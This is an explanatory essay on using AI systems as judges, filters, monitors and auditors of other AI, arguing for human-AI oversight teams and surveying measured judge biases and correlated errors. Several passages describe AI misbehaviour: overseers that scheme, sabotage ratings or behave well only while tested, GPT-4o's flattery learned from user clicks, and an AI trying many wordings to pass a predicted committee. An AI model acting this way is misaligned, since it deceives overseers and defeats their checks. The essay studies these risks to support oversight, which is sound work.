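# Using AI to oversee other AI systems, and the case for starting with human-AI teams

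## What does it mean for one AI to oversee another, and why is it expected?

AI oversight of AI means using one AI system, called an AI overseer, to judge, moderate, monitor or audit another. Most overseers today are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and so are most of the systems they oversee. The practice is already common. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that companies, outside organisations and governments use AI models to track how other AI systems behave during training, evaluation and deployment. Many researchers expect overseers to eventually do most of the oversight, because AI systems produce more than people can read and some of what they produce is too hard for people to judge. Many of these researchers also want people to work alongside the overseers at first, to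 measure how reliable the overseers are before anyone depends on them.

### Five jobs for an overseer

An AI judge receives a question with one answer or two competing answers, usually along with written criteria, and returns a score or a preference, sometimes with an explanation. A publisher might use one to rate chatbot-written summaries of its novels. The attraction, according to Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, is that a person can need hours to read the book before grading the summary, while an AI system needs seconds. The grade has no standard form. Huyen compared three open-source tools that rate how faithful an answer is to its source, and found that one uses a scale from 1 to 5, another uses 0 or 1, and the third uses yes or no.

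An AI critic also receives an answer, but it lists the answer's flaws and leaves the verdict to a person. For example, a tenant might have one model summarise a lease and a second model, the critic, list what the summary got wrong.

An output filter sits between a model and its users. It receives each message going in or out, compares it with a written policy, and passes it or blocks it. An airline could use one to stop its chatbot from promising refunds that the airline does not give. (Air Canada, Huyen recalls, had to pay damages after its chatbot gave a passenger false information.)

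An AI monitor watches an agent, which is an AI system that takes many steps with little help, such as running code or sending messages. The monitor receives a record of the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The monitor raises an alert when something looks wrong. For example, it should flag an agent that was asked to book a holiday but starts opening the family's tax returns.

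An AI auditor receives access to a system and a question about it, runs a series of tests, and writes a report. The loan program described in Boing Boing's *Artificial intelligence won't destroy the human race anytime soon* (2016) would be a good candidate for such an audit. Even if a bank keeps race out of the program's data, the program may still use zip codes as a proxy for race, and a person would struggle to notice. An AI auditor could send the program thousands of invented applications that differ only in zip code and report what changed.

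These names describe roles, and one model can have several. For example, Huyen reports that many teams also use an AI judge as a filter, showing users only the responses it approves.

### How to tell whether an overseer is any good

Testing an overseer requires a set of cases with known answers, which researchers call the ground truth. For a fraud detector, Huyen explains, analysts label a batch of transactions as fraudulent or honest, and developers compare the program's classifications with those labels. The ground truth is therefore whatever the analysts wrote down, including any mistakes. For open-ended work such as essays, nobody can write out every acceptable response in advance, so the label is somebody's opinion of each response as it comes.

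An overseer's detection rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, because an overseer can score perfectly on detection by flagging everything. False alarms can also do harm. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) mentions drivers' complaints about automatic emergency brakes that stop the car on a false alarm and endanger other traffic. Where a miss would do more harm than a false alarm, developers accept more false alarms. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, designed the first screening layer for its own agents to catch as much as possible, even if that meant some false alarms.

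The base rate is how common bad cases are among everything the overseer examines, and it affects how likely an alarm is to be right. If half of a person's email is fraudulent, nearly every alarm from a decent filter will be right. If fraud turns up only once in several years, nearly every alarm from the same filter will be false, because there is so much harmless mail for it to misjudge. An overseer can therefore do well on a test set full of bad cases and still give mostly false alarms in use, where serious misbehaviour is, one hopes, rare.

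### Where people come in

People can have different roles alongside an AI overseer. They can keep deciding every case, as a radiologist does when correcting each AI-written scan report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight.

People can instead decide only selected cases and leave the rest to the overseer. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes this arrangement at OpenAI, where automated layers examine the agents' activity and alert human responders when they find signs of a problem that could need intervention.

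They can check samples. How far a sample goes depends on how rare the failures are. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, work this out for a scheme in which examiners question AI researchers, face to face, about work that AI systems may largely have produced, to see whether the researchers understand it. If a quarter of all pieces of work would fail, 17 examinations at random give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, it takes 90. (Both figures assume that failures are independent of one another.)

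Or people can write the rules and evaluate the overseer instead of reviewing individual cases. In *AI auditing AI*, an opinion piece, the public-policy scholar Shark says that most experts expect something like this, with people setting the standards and interpreting the results while AI does the large-scale checking. He offers no survey to support that claim. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar role for developers, who watch for a decline in a system's accuracy over many cases and retrain it.

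A person can hold any of these positions in name only. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. They argue that an overseer needs to understand when to act and have enough control to do so.

### Volume: more than people can read

The strain is clearest in software. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, describes a coming stage in which hundreds to thousands of agents run at once and people "monitor by exception".

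The percentages come from the companies themselves, and the quotations come from some of the heaviest users of AI. Outside the labs, Bodkin and colleagues found that code output has risen in leading open-source AI projects while human reviewers write fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Reviewers might also comment less because the code is cleaner, so this evidence is only suggestive.

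None of this proves that people cannot keep up, since a company could slow down or hire more reviewers. But as long as companies do neither, either another AI will read what people don't get to, or nobody will.

When there is too much work for people to review all of it, they can still tell good work from bad when they look, so they have a good way to test an AI overseer by reviewing a sample of the work it approved.

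### Difficulty: answers that people cannot judge

That check fails when a question is too hard for the expert. Huyen points out that most people can tell when a first-grader's sum is wrong, but few can do the same for doctoral-level mathematics. If an expert can't tell whether an answer is right, their label is no longer a reliable ground truth, and adding ten more experts of the same ability may not fix the problem.

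The damage goes beyond testing, because human ratings also train the models, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns to continue text from a large body of writing. People then rate or compare its answers. Developers typically fit a second model to those ratings to predict how a person would rate a new answer. Then they adjust the language model, over many rounds, towards answers with high predicted ratings. A small amount of rating can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that people preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with about 20,000 hours of human feedback, to a model a hundred times larger without such training.

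Errors in the ratings get the same leverage. Training pushes the model towards whatever the raters approve of, so if they approve of confident mistakes, the model will make more of them. OpenAI warned in 2022 that its models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear instead of the truth. Something close to that seems to have happened with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became so flattering that the company withdrew an update. According to *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, the flattery came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The post was written in a fury, so its diagnosis deserves some caution. If it is right, the ratings went wrong even on ordinary conversations, and people have less to go on when they rate work they cannot follow.

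Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding. In practice, the two problems are hard to separate. Anyone can reject a gibberish summary of a book, but catching the errors in a fluent, subtly wrong one may take ten hours with the book. A reviewer with ten minutes is in much the same position as one who could never have caught them.

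### From "AI Guardians" to OpenAI's plan

The proposal that AI should oversee AI is older than the language models that now do it. In 2016, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni called for a new class of systems that they named AI Guardians. They pointed out that many AI systems keep learning after launch. A self-driving car, for example, might learn to break the speed limit by copying the drivers around it. They argued that no person could follow such changes in real time and that the programs were becoming opaque even to their own programmers, so an AI monitor should accompany the car. They also imagined AI auditors for the systems that recommend treatments in intensive care, and AI enforcers that would alert a military contractor's clients if the contractor kept ignoring warnings about its cyber defences.

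Etzioni and Etzioni thought that a guardian did not have to be more intelligent than the system it guards, just as a household circuit breaker is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The analogy is limited because a circuit breaker responds to one physical quantity with a known limit, and nobody has such a quantity for lawfulness or honesty. Etzioni and Etzioni also said that a guardian must be capable enough to avoid being outwitted, which is a harder requirement to meet. They wanted people to guard the guardians, with an off switch for every system.

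In the same year, Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote about scalable oversight, which became the usual name for the problem. Bodkin and colleagues summarise the 2016 definition as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI, which is close to the volume problem. By late 2022 the emphasis had moved to difficulty. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

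OpenAI's plan of August 2022, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, had three steps. OpenAI would train models with human feedback, as it already did. It would then train models to help people evaluate other models' work. One such model wrote chapter summaries for people judging the summary of a whole book. Another wrote critical comments on summaries, which helped people find 50% more flaws on average. Finally, AI systems would do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and human researchers would move from producing this research to reviewing it.

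That last step depends entirely on OpenAI's belief that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. OpenAI also listed doubts about the plan. An AI assistant's subtle biases could grow as people relied on it for evaluation, and the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless someone had aligned it first.

In 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, but it dissolved the team in 2024. Scalable oversight protocols use AI to assist human evaluators. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading developer using them in production, though undocumented cases may exist because developers publish little about how they train their models.

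OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated review followed by a human response. By the time of *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most of the settings where it deploys them. This monitoring differs a little from the 2022 plan, in which AI helped a person evaluate a hard answer. AI now does the first reading, and the person waits for an alert.

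AI systems have begun to do research. The available figure comes from Anthropic and covers AI research in general. The company reports that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. This means that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can do all three without understanding what they approve.

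## Why is it argued that people and AI should do the overseeing together at first?

The case for starting with human-AI teams is mostly about order. One can accept that AI overseers will eventually do most of the reading and still want people to judge alongside them first, taking a smaller part only if the overseers do well. The argument has five premises:

1. An AI overseer's reliability has to be measured against something other than itself or a similar model. Otherwise the question of who checks the checker only moves back a step.
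2. People and AI make different mistakes, so together they can catch more.
3. Finding out what people value partly means asking them.
4. A capable overseer might mislead people, who have long experience of guarding against untrustworthy people but little of guarding against untrustworthy AI.
5. Working together produces the records on which later trust can rest.

The premises about mistakes, values and misleading overseers come from *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). Jain and colleagues give them as reasons to keep people involved even if AI judges become better than human ones. They expect the human role to change, perhaps from rating answers to writing the rules, but they do not propose ending joint oversight. The "at first" part of the argument comes from the premises about measurement and records.

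### Who checks the checker?

Shark asks who audits an AI that audits another AI. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the same worry when he asked who would guard the guards that a husband set over his wife. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) explained that a second guard who watches the first needs a third, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

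Hurwicz thought that the regress of guards who need guards often stops in practice. Some rules need no guard, such as a parking lot's exit rule enforced by spikes that slash the tyres of anyone leaving the wrong way. Some officials are honest without supervision. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption. Guards can even form a circle, in which the first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The circle works only if being watched makes a guard truthful.

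Hurwicz was concerned with guards who know the right thing to do but may not do it. An AI overseer can also fail by being wrong, and having overseers check one another in a circle doesn't help if they are all wrong about the same thing. For example, if a model has learned a false date for a battle, three copies of it will all mark that date as correct.

In ordinary research, an AI judge can end up being checked against another AI. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges on 54 collections of computer code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on the experts' scores labelled the other 39. So for most of the collections, a judge that "agreed with the ground truth" had agreed with another model. The paper calls this a real weakness.

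An AI judge can look accurate and still give badly wrong results, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge's marks match the true marks 85% of the time. The chatbot's measured score will be 95% if all the judge's mistakes are wrong answers that it passed, and 65% if they are all right answers that it failed. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so a judge would need to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time, for every model, to guarantee the right ranking without further assumptions.

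A judge weaker than the models it grades can even reverse their ranking. For example, on a test of yes-or-no questions, every model might correctly answer all the questions the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge would mark those additional correct answers as mistakes, so the model with the most correct answers would get the lowest score.

The usual remedy is to check a small sample against trusted labels and correct the judge's total accordingly. If the judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers, but its pass rate on the checked sample is six percentage points too high, the corrected estimate is 84%. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings exceeded half only when the best models of the day judged much weaker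 ones. AI judges therefore save the least labelling when they grade the newest models.

The trusted labels don't have to come from people. *FormalJudge* (2026) proposes formal proof as a way to avoid the circularity, because a program that checks logical statements gives guarantees that don't depend on the model under examination. But someone must first translate a rule such as "don't mislead the customer" into logic, and the proof covers only what they managed to translate. Software tests can do a similar job, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that test suites differ in coverage, and that some benchmarks check an agent's work using access that a real deployment may not have. The premise therefore requires only that the labels be independent of the model under examination. People are needed where no proof, test or later outcome can settle the matter, which is the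 case for much of what overseers judge.

### Different mistakes

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad cases, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of bad cases will get past both. If they miss the same cases, the second reviewer will catch nothing the first missed. Adding a second reviewer can also increase false alarms. If either reviewer can raise an alarm, and each wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, the pair will wrongly flag about 19%, assuming those errors are unrelated too.

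AI models seem to be poor partners for each other in that they tend to make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

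These findings count against using a second AI as an independent check. They support bringing in people less strongly, because they compare AIs with each other or people with each other, not people with AI. Models learn from what people write, so they might well share some of our mistakes.

Jain and colleagues compared an AI judge with people on a fact-checking task. The AI was more accurate overall, but people were more accurate on the cases where it was least confident, so sending those cases to people raised overall accuracy. The researchers give two reasons why such gaps might last. AI ability is uneven, so a model that is better on average may still do unexpectedly badly on certain problems. A model that learns to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses may also be less able to fool a team whose members have different weaknesses.

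Both reasons are guesses about future systems, and Jain and colleagues word them cautiously. They call human-AI complementarity a "moving target", partly because the assistance that helped people early in the study stopped helping once they had more practice. They also accept that if AI alone consistently beats human-AI teams, which they call the default trajectory, there is little reason to keep people in most decisions.

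### Asking people what they value

Suppose a town must decide whether a care robot may tell relatives that an elderly man has started drinking again. The robot's makers can look up the law and the medical facts, but they also need to know what residents find acceptable, which may have changed since the robot was trained. Jain and colleagues argue that values keep evolving, and that AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. They write that people are "definitionally" more accurate than AI on questions of preference.

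When Bridgers, Jain and colleagues presented the work on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a commenter they address as Charlie objected that people's answers do not directly reveal some underlying truth. People answer differently in different contexts, may disown an answer when asked whether they stand by it, and may prefer to leave the question to a non-human process. This would be a paradox if people were always right about their own values.

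In reply, Bridgers and colleagues conceded that any particular group of people can misjudge what it values, especially under time pressure. But they claimed that people are the source of information about human values, however hard that information is to get. If nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, they argued, the action is not in line with human values. They suggested that carefully chosen people could deliberate over a series of questions, an AI could turn their answers into draft rules, and the people could then criticise the draft.

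Charlie answered that such a committee is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict it. Before an important decision, the AI could predict what the committee would say about its proposal and use that as feedback, and the committee wouldn't have to meet if the prediction was accurate. He added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than one that exists only in the AI's calculations.

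Sophie Bridgers, replying for the authors, asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. Testing them, she said, would require some form of human input. She agreed that human input could be more limited if the predictions passed, but said some would still be necessary because values change and systems drift.

This reply turns a question about values into one about measuring how closely predicted verdicts match real ones. The town can measure this only if the committee sometimes meets, though perhaps not often. The comparison will be least informative for new kinds of cases, where the town most wants to know whether the predictions are right. A predicted committee may also be vulnerable to manipulation, because an AI could try a thousand wordings of its proposal on the prediction and submit the one that passes.

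Knowing what people would decide is also different from letting them decide. Even a very accurate opinion poll does not make an election unnecessary, because the winner's right to govern comes from the vote. People who think that decisions about values need that kind of authority will want the committee to meet even if its verdict is predictable. For people who only want the right answer, Charlie's objection is hard to reject once the testing is done.

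Members of real committees also disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) notes that researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one "correct" label, even when the raters disagree on principle and there may be no single correct label. An AI judge chosen for how well it matches those labels can perform up to 34% worse than the judge another method would have picked. Asking people what they value therefore includes recording how they disagreed.

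### Overseers that might mislead

Jain and colleagues warn that AI systems may become able to scheme and to sabotage the rating process. People can do both too, but the paper's argument is that we have far more experience deciding which people to trust with important decisions and protecting those decisions from bad actors.

Hurwicz gives an example of that experience. An agency's staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Another supervisor would just have taken a share too. The scheme ended when higher judicial officials set up a sting operation, which advanced their own careers and protected them from blame.

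Some of this applies to AI. Developers can run thousands of stings on an overseer by slipping in fake cases of misbehaviour. It is harder to find an equivalent of career ambition, since nobody knows what would tempt a language model as higher office tempts a judge. An overseer built from the same model as the system it watches creates a problem like the bribery chain, because a hidden aim in one would probably be in the other too.

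Long experience does not guarantee success. Hurwicz calls his own evidence "casual empiricism" and mentions Prohibition as a law that was never effectively enforced. Adding people to the team does not guarantee that they will notice deception, either. In the DeepMind experiments, people who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided people on the cases the AI got wrong. An AI that meant to mislead them could presumably do more damage than this one, which was only mistaken.

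### Building a record

If a bank's staff and its AI overseer separately judge the same chatbot conversations for six months, the bank will know where they disagreed and, after investigating, who was right. It can then let the AI oversee routine conversations about opening hours on its own and keep people reviewing complaints about debt.

The record has to contain more than an accuracy score. If the chatbot is wrong in 5% of conversations, an overseer that approves everything is 95% accurate but catches no errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore recommends measuring how often the checker accepts the errors that the worker actually makes. The opposite mistake, rejecting correct work, can also go unnoticed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by AI overseers and found that elaborate accounts of how the work was done led some overseers to confidently reject correct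 work. Consistency proves little on its own, since an overseer can be wrong in the same way every time, so *Who judges the judges?* (2026) recommends testing AI judges for validity as well as reliability.

A small version of this joint work already exists. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a program generates tests for AI judges, and people accept, reject or edit the tests before any judge takes them.

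A bad procedure can make the record unreliable. If the bank's staff see the overseer's verdict before giving their own, they may agree only out of deference. The record also covers only one version of the overseer and the conversations that happened to come up, so the bank has to build another when the model changes.

The problem is worse if the overseer might be deceptive, because one that wanted to mislead the bank would have good reason to behave well during those six months. Bridgers noted in the forum exchange that a system aware of its situation could act differently in deployment than in training. A good record is therefore decent evidence that the overseer makes few honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it isn't deceptive. Testing it with stings helps only if it can't tell them from real cases.

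Still, one reason to start collecting early is that people may not be able to produce a useful record later. Jain and colleagues expect trustworthy expert labels to become harder to obtain as AI improves, and they suspect that good labels are already out of reach in some areas, such as moral reasoning.

### Too slow, or only for show

Some people would rather skip the joint stage. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim argues that human review is already failing, because a single fraud model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour and the record of an agent's actions can be too long for anyone to interpret. When markets crash in seconds, human reviewers can at best explain the damage afterwards. He wants a separate AI to watch each system while people set the rules and thresholds, with every action logged and reversible.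 Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But researchers with nothing to sell have similar complaints about human labels, which *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes as costly, slow and inconsistent when evaluation has to run continuously.

A joint stage doesn't require people to approve every transaction by hand, which Kazim rightly says is impossible at millions an hour. People can judge a random sample while the AI acts on everything. A sample of 400 cases is enough to estimate an error rate to within about five percentage points, whether the total is ten thousand or ten million, though rare failures need far larger samples. Kazim also dismisses sampled audits, because the systems change so quickly that yesterday's sample may come from a system that no longer exists. That is a fair objection to relying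 on one old sample, but the people in his own scheme have to choose thresholds for when the AI may act alone, and they would be guessing without measurements.

Joint oversight also causes delays, which sampling does not eliminate. An attack may be under way while people and AI compare verdicts, and waiting for human approval may harm a company more than the AI overseer's mistakes would. In such settings, the sensible joint stage would let the AI act at once and have people judge its actions afterwards, provided the actions can be undone.

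Another complaint is that having a human overseer in name only makes matters worse. Kazim calls human supervision of individual decisions at this scale "a comforting fiction". A company with a bored employee clicking "approve" may think it doesn't need the other safeguards it might have built if it knew it had no human check. Customers and regulators may be falsely reassured too.

This is a good argument against claiming human oversight that isn't really happening. A supporter of the joint stage can accept all of it and ask the company to show that its reviewers sometimes overrule the AI and are usually right when they do. If the company cannot show that, it should stop advertising human oversight. It would also have no independent record of how well its AI overseer performs, so it would have little reason to trust the overseer more.

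### Never the final arbiter

Shark raises the opposite objection. He welcomes AI auditors but holds that human judgment "must remain the final arbiter". On this view, the joint stage should not end, or at least should not lead to AI making the final decisions.

The dangers Kazim lists, including shared blind spots and too much trust in "AI-certified AI", are reasons for caution about present systems, and they would weaken if the systems proved accurate and independent. An argument for keeping humans in authority however accurate AI becomes needs a different basis, and Hurwicz's argument about voters suggests one. Voters stand above the other guardians because they can remove officials, and his argument doesn't require them to understand the officials' work better than the officials do. Likewise, someone who loses a home because of an AI's verdict may be owed a person who can hear the appeal,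 change the result and answer for it. Kazim partly agrees, writing that there is no accountability without humans.

A final arbiter need not judge every case, just as a supreme court hears only a few. This position is therefore compatible with a much smaller human role, and even with Kazim's plan, as long as people can reopen decisions. Its main weakness is that the person reviewing a decision may not be competent to follow the case. If that person has to ask another AI what to think, it is doubtful that their formal authority gives them control in practice.

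### If AI judges became more accurate everywhere

The argument for human-AI teams assumes that people and AI make different mistakes. That has to be tested, and the biggest threat to it is better AI. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time and people 90%, on every kind of case that anyone can identify in advance. Then no kind of case would be worth handing over to people, though their disagreements with the AI could still flag possible errors. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases with unrelated mistakes, people would disagree with the AI about 116 times, and those disagreements would include 18 of its 20 errors. But the AI would be right in the other 98, and telling the two groups apart would take something better than a human opinion.

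As a matter of logic, developers would still need an independent standard to check the judge against, but human judgment would no longer be a good one. Measured against those same human labels, the judge that is 98% accurate would appear to be only about 88% accurate. Developers would have to rely more on proofs, tests and outcomes.

The premise about values is partly conceptual. If whether a decision is good depends partly on whether people endorse it, an AI's greater accuracy about other things can't replace their endorsement. How often people need to be asked is an empirical question, and it could be rarely if AI can accurately predict what they would endorse.

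Even an accurate AI overseer could lie to people, and a more capable one could probably lie better. Whether any given overseer would do so is an empirical question. We lack experience with AI now, but that should change with practice.

Whether joint work produces useful records is also an empirical question, and it depends on whether people can tell good work from bad. Once they no longer can, the most trustworthy human records will be old records of overseers that nobody uses any more.

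## How does an AI judge grade another AI, and how is the judge checked?

Most AI judges are ordinary language models with written instructions. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to know how often its chatbot correctly answers questions about taking medicines together. The chain's staff write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "reject any answer that leaves out an interaction named in the leaflet". A program sends the judge the rubric, a customer's question and the chatbot's answer, and records the verdict.

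The wording of the judge's instructions affects its scores. Huyen points out that if a chatbot's average score rises from 90% to 92% in the same month that somebody fixes a typo in those instructions, nobody can be sure whether the chatbot improved or the judge became more lenient. Giving a judge graded examples can make it more consistent. In a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, which Huyen describes, adding examples raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but quadrupled the cost.

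The judge can grade one answer at a time or compare two. Grading single answers lets the pharmacy estimate how often its chatbot is right. Comparing answers helps the pharmacy choose between two chatbots, but the better of two answers may still be dangerous.

AI judges sometimes prefer an answer because of its position, so evaluators often ask about each pair twice and swap the answers the second time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses this procedure. If the judge picks a different answer the second time, the evaluator can record a tie. Recording a tie cancels the advantage of position, but Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, note that it also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

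The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same input, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a roughly 40-fold difference in stability between judges.

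A common response to inconsistent verdicts is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. This makes the judge's usual opinion more likely to win, even when that opinion is wrong. If a judge has a 70% chance of being right about a particular answer, the majority of five independent samples will be right 84% of the time. But if it has only a 30% chance, the majority will be right 16% of the time.

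The share of samples that agree with the majority can serve as a confidence score. If nine of ten samples reject an answer, the score is 0.9, and developers can send low-scoring cases to people. The score measures the judge's consistency, not its accuracy. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The judge with the most repeatable verdicts, a small model called Qwen 3 8B, also had the strongest bias towards answers in one position.

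### Order, length and family resemblance

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and calculated how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, so those models might do better in normal use.

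Order can affect many verdicts even when the gap is small, because reversals in favour of the first answer can cancel out reversals in favour of the second. In the same study, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with expert preferences, and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of JudgeBench pairs.

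Claude Opus 4.6 handled changes in order well in both of those tests, but *Tampered ML* (2026) found that it had one of the most visible position effects when judging research. Models in that study chose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. Sometimes a model chose the original in one order and the flawed version in the other. When Opus 4.6 did this, it could usually still find the flaw. Its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, according to another AI that checked the explanations.

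Even the direction of the bias can vary. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but it mostly favoured the second on the summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). When swapping the order of those summaries changed its verdict, it had picked whichever summary came second in 273 cases and whichever came first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lopsided, at 794 to 1, although its gap on MT-Bench was only 4.1 points. The pharmacy would therefore learn little from a published bias score and should measure the bias on its own questions.

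Length seems to influence AI judges less than it did. Huyen reports a 2023 study by Wu and Aji in which GPT-4 and Claude-1 preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, these tests used ordinary pairs of answers and a single rubric, so they don't show what today's judges do when someone pads a false answer to make it look thorough.

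A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, because a good model's answers may deserve to win. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 experiment, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 a 25% higher one, but these differences could reflect favouritism, better answers, or both. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and still found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias of this kind.

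Awuni and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour models from their own family by comparing the support that the same answers got from a judge in their family and from other judges. They used four families of freely downloadable models, all from older generations. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 62% support, while the other judges gave them 54% on average. Judges in all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Simply checking whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to others would have made Qwen look very biased, because its answers were the strongest, and would have hidden the bias of Yi, whose answers were the weakest.

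Judges may favour text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. They found this text easier to predict, and when Awuni and colleagues accounted for that, the measured favouritism fell by 61%. The researchers call this an association because they did not test whether changing the text's predictability changed the favouritism.

Other results make the size of the problem uncertain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that judges often look biased towards themselves because they are unsure which answer is right. Comparing each judge with a baseline built from similarly capable models removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on a set of maths problems. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, though, seven of the eleven models still had a significant preference for their own answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern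 of self-preference among its three leading judges.

### Similar models and shared mistakes

Choosing a judge from another company may not solve the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The models also answered a multiple-choice version of the questions, which measured their accuracy and how often they made the same mistakes as the judges. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

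For example, a large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model got 51% right on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model got 41%. A likely reason is that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so a mistake it would have made itself looks correct.

Shared mistakes also limit what a second judge can add. Two judges that each err on 10% of items will both err on only 1% of them if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share is:

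0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%

The second judge now catches only 45% of the first judge's errors, instead of 90%.

For a larger panel, researchers often estimate how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information. This number of "effective votes" is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families and got 2.2. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested judges on product descriptions, found similar losses.

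| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, several set-ups per family | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

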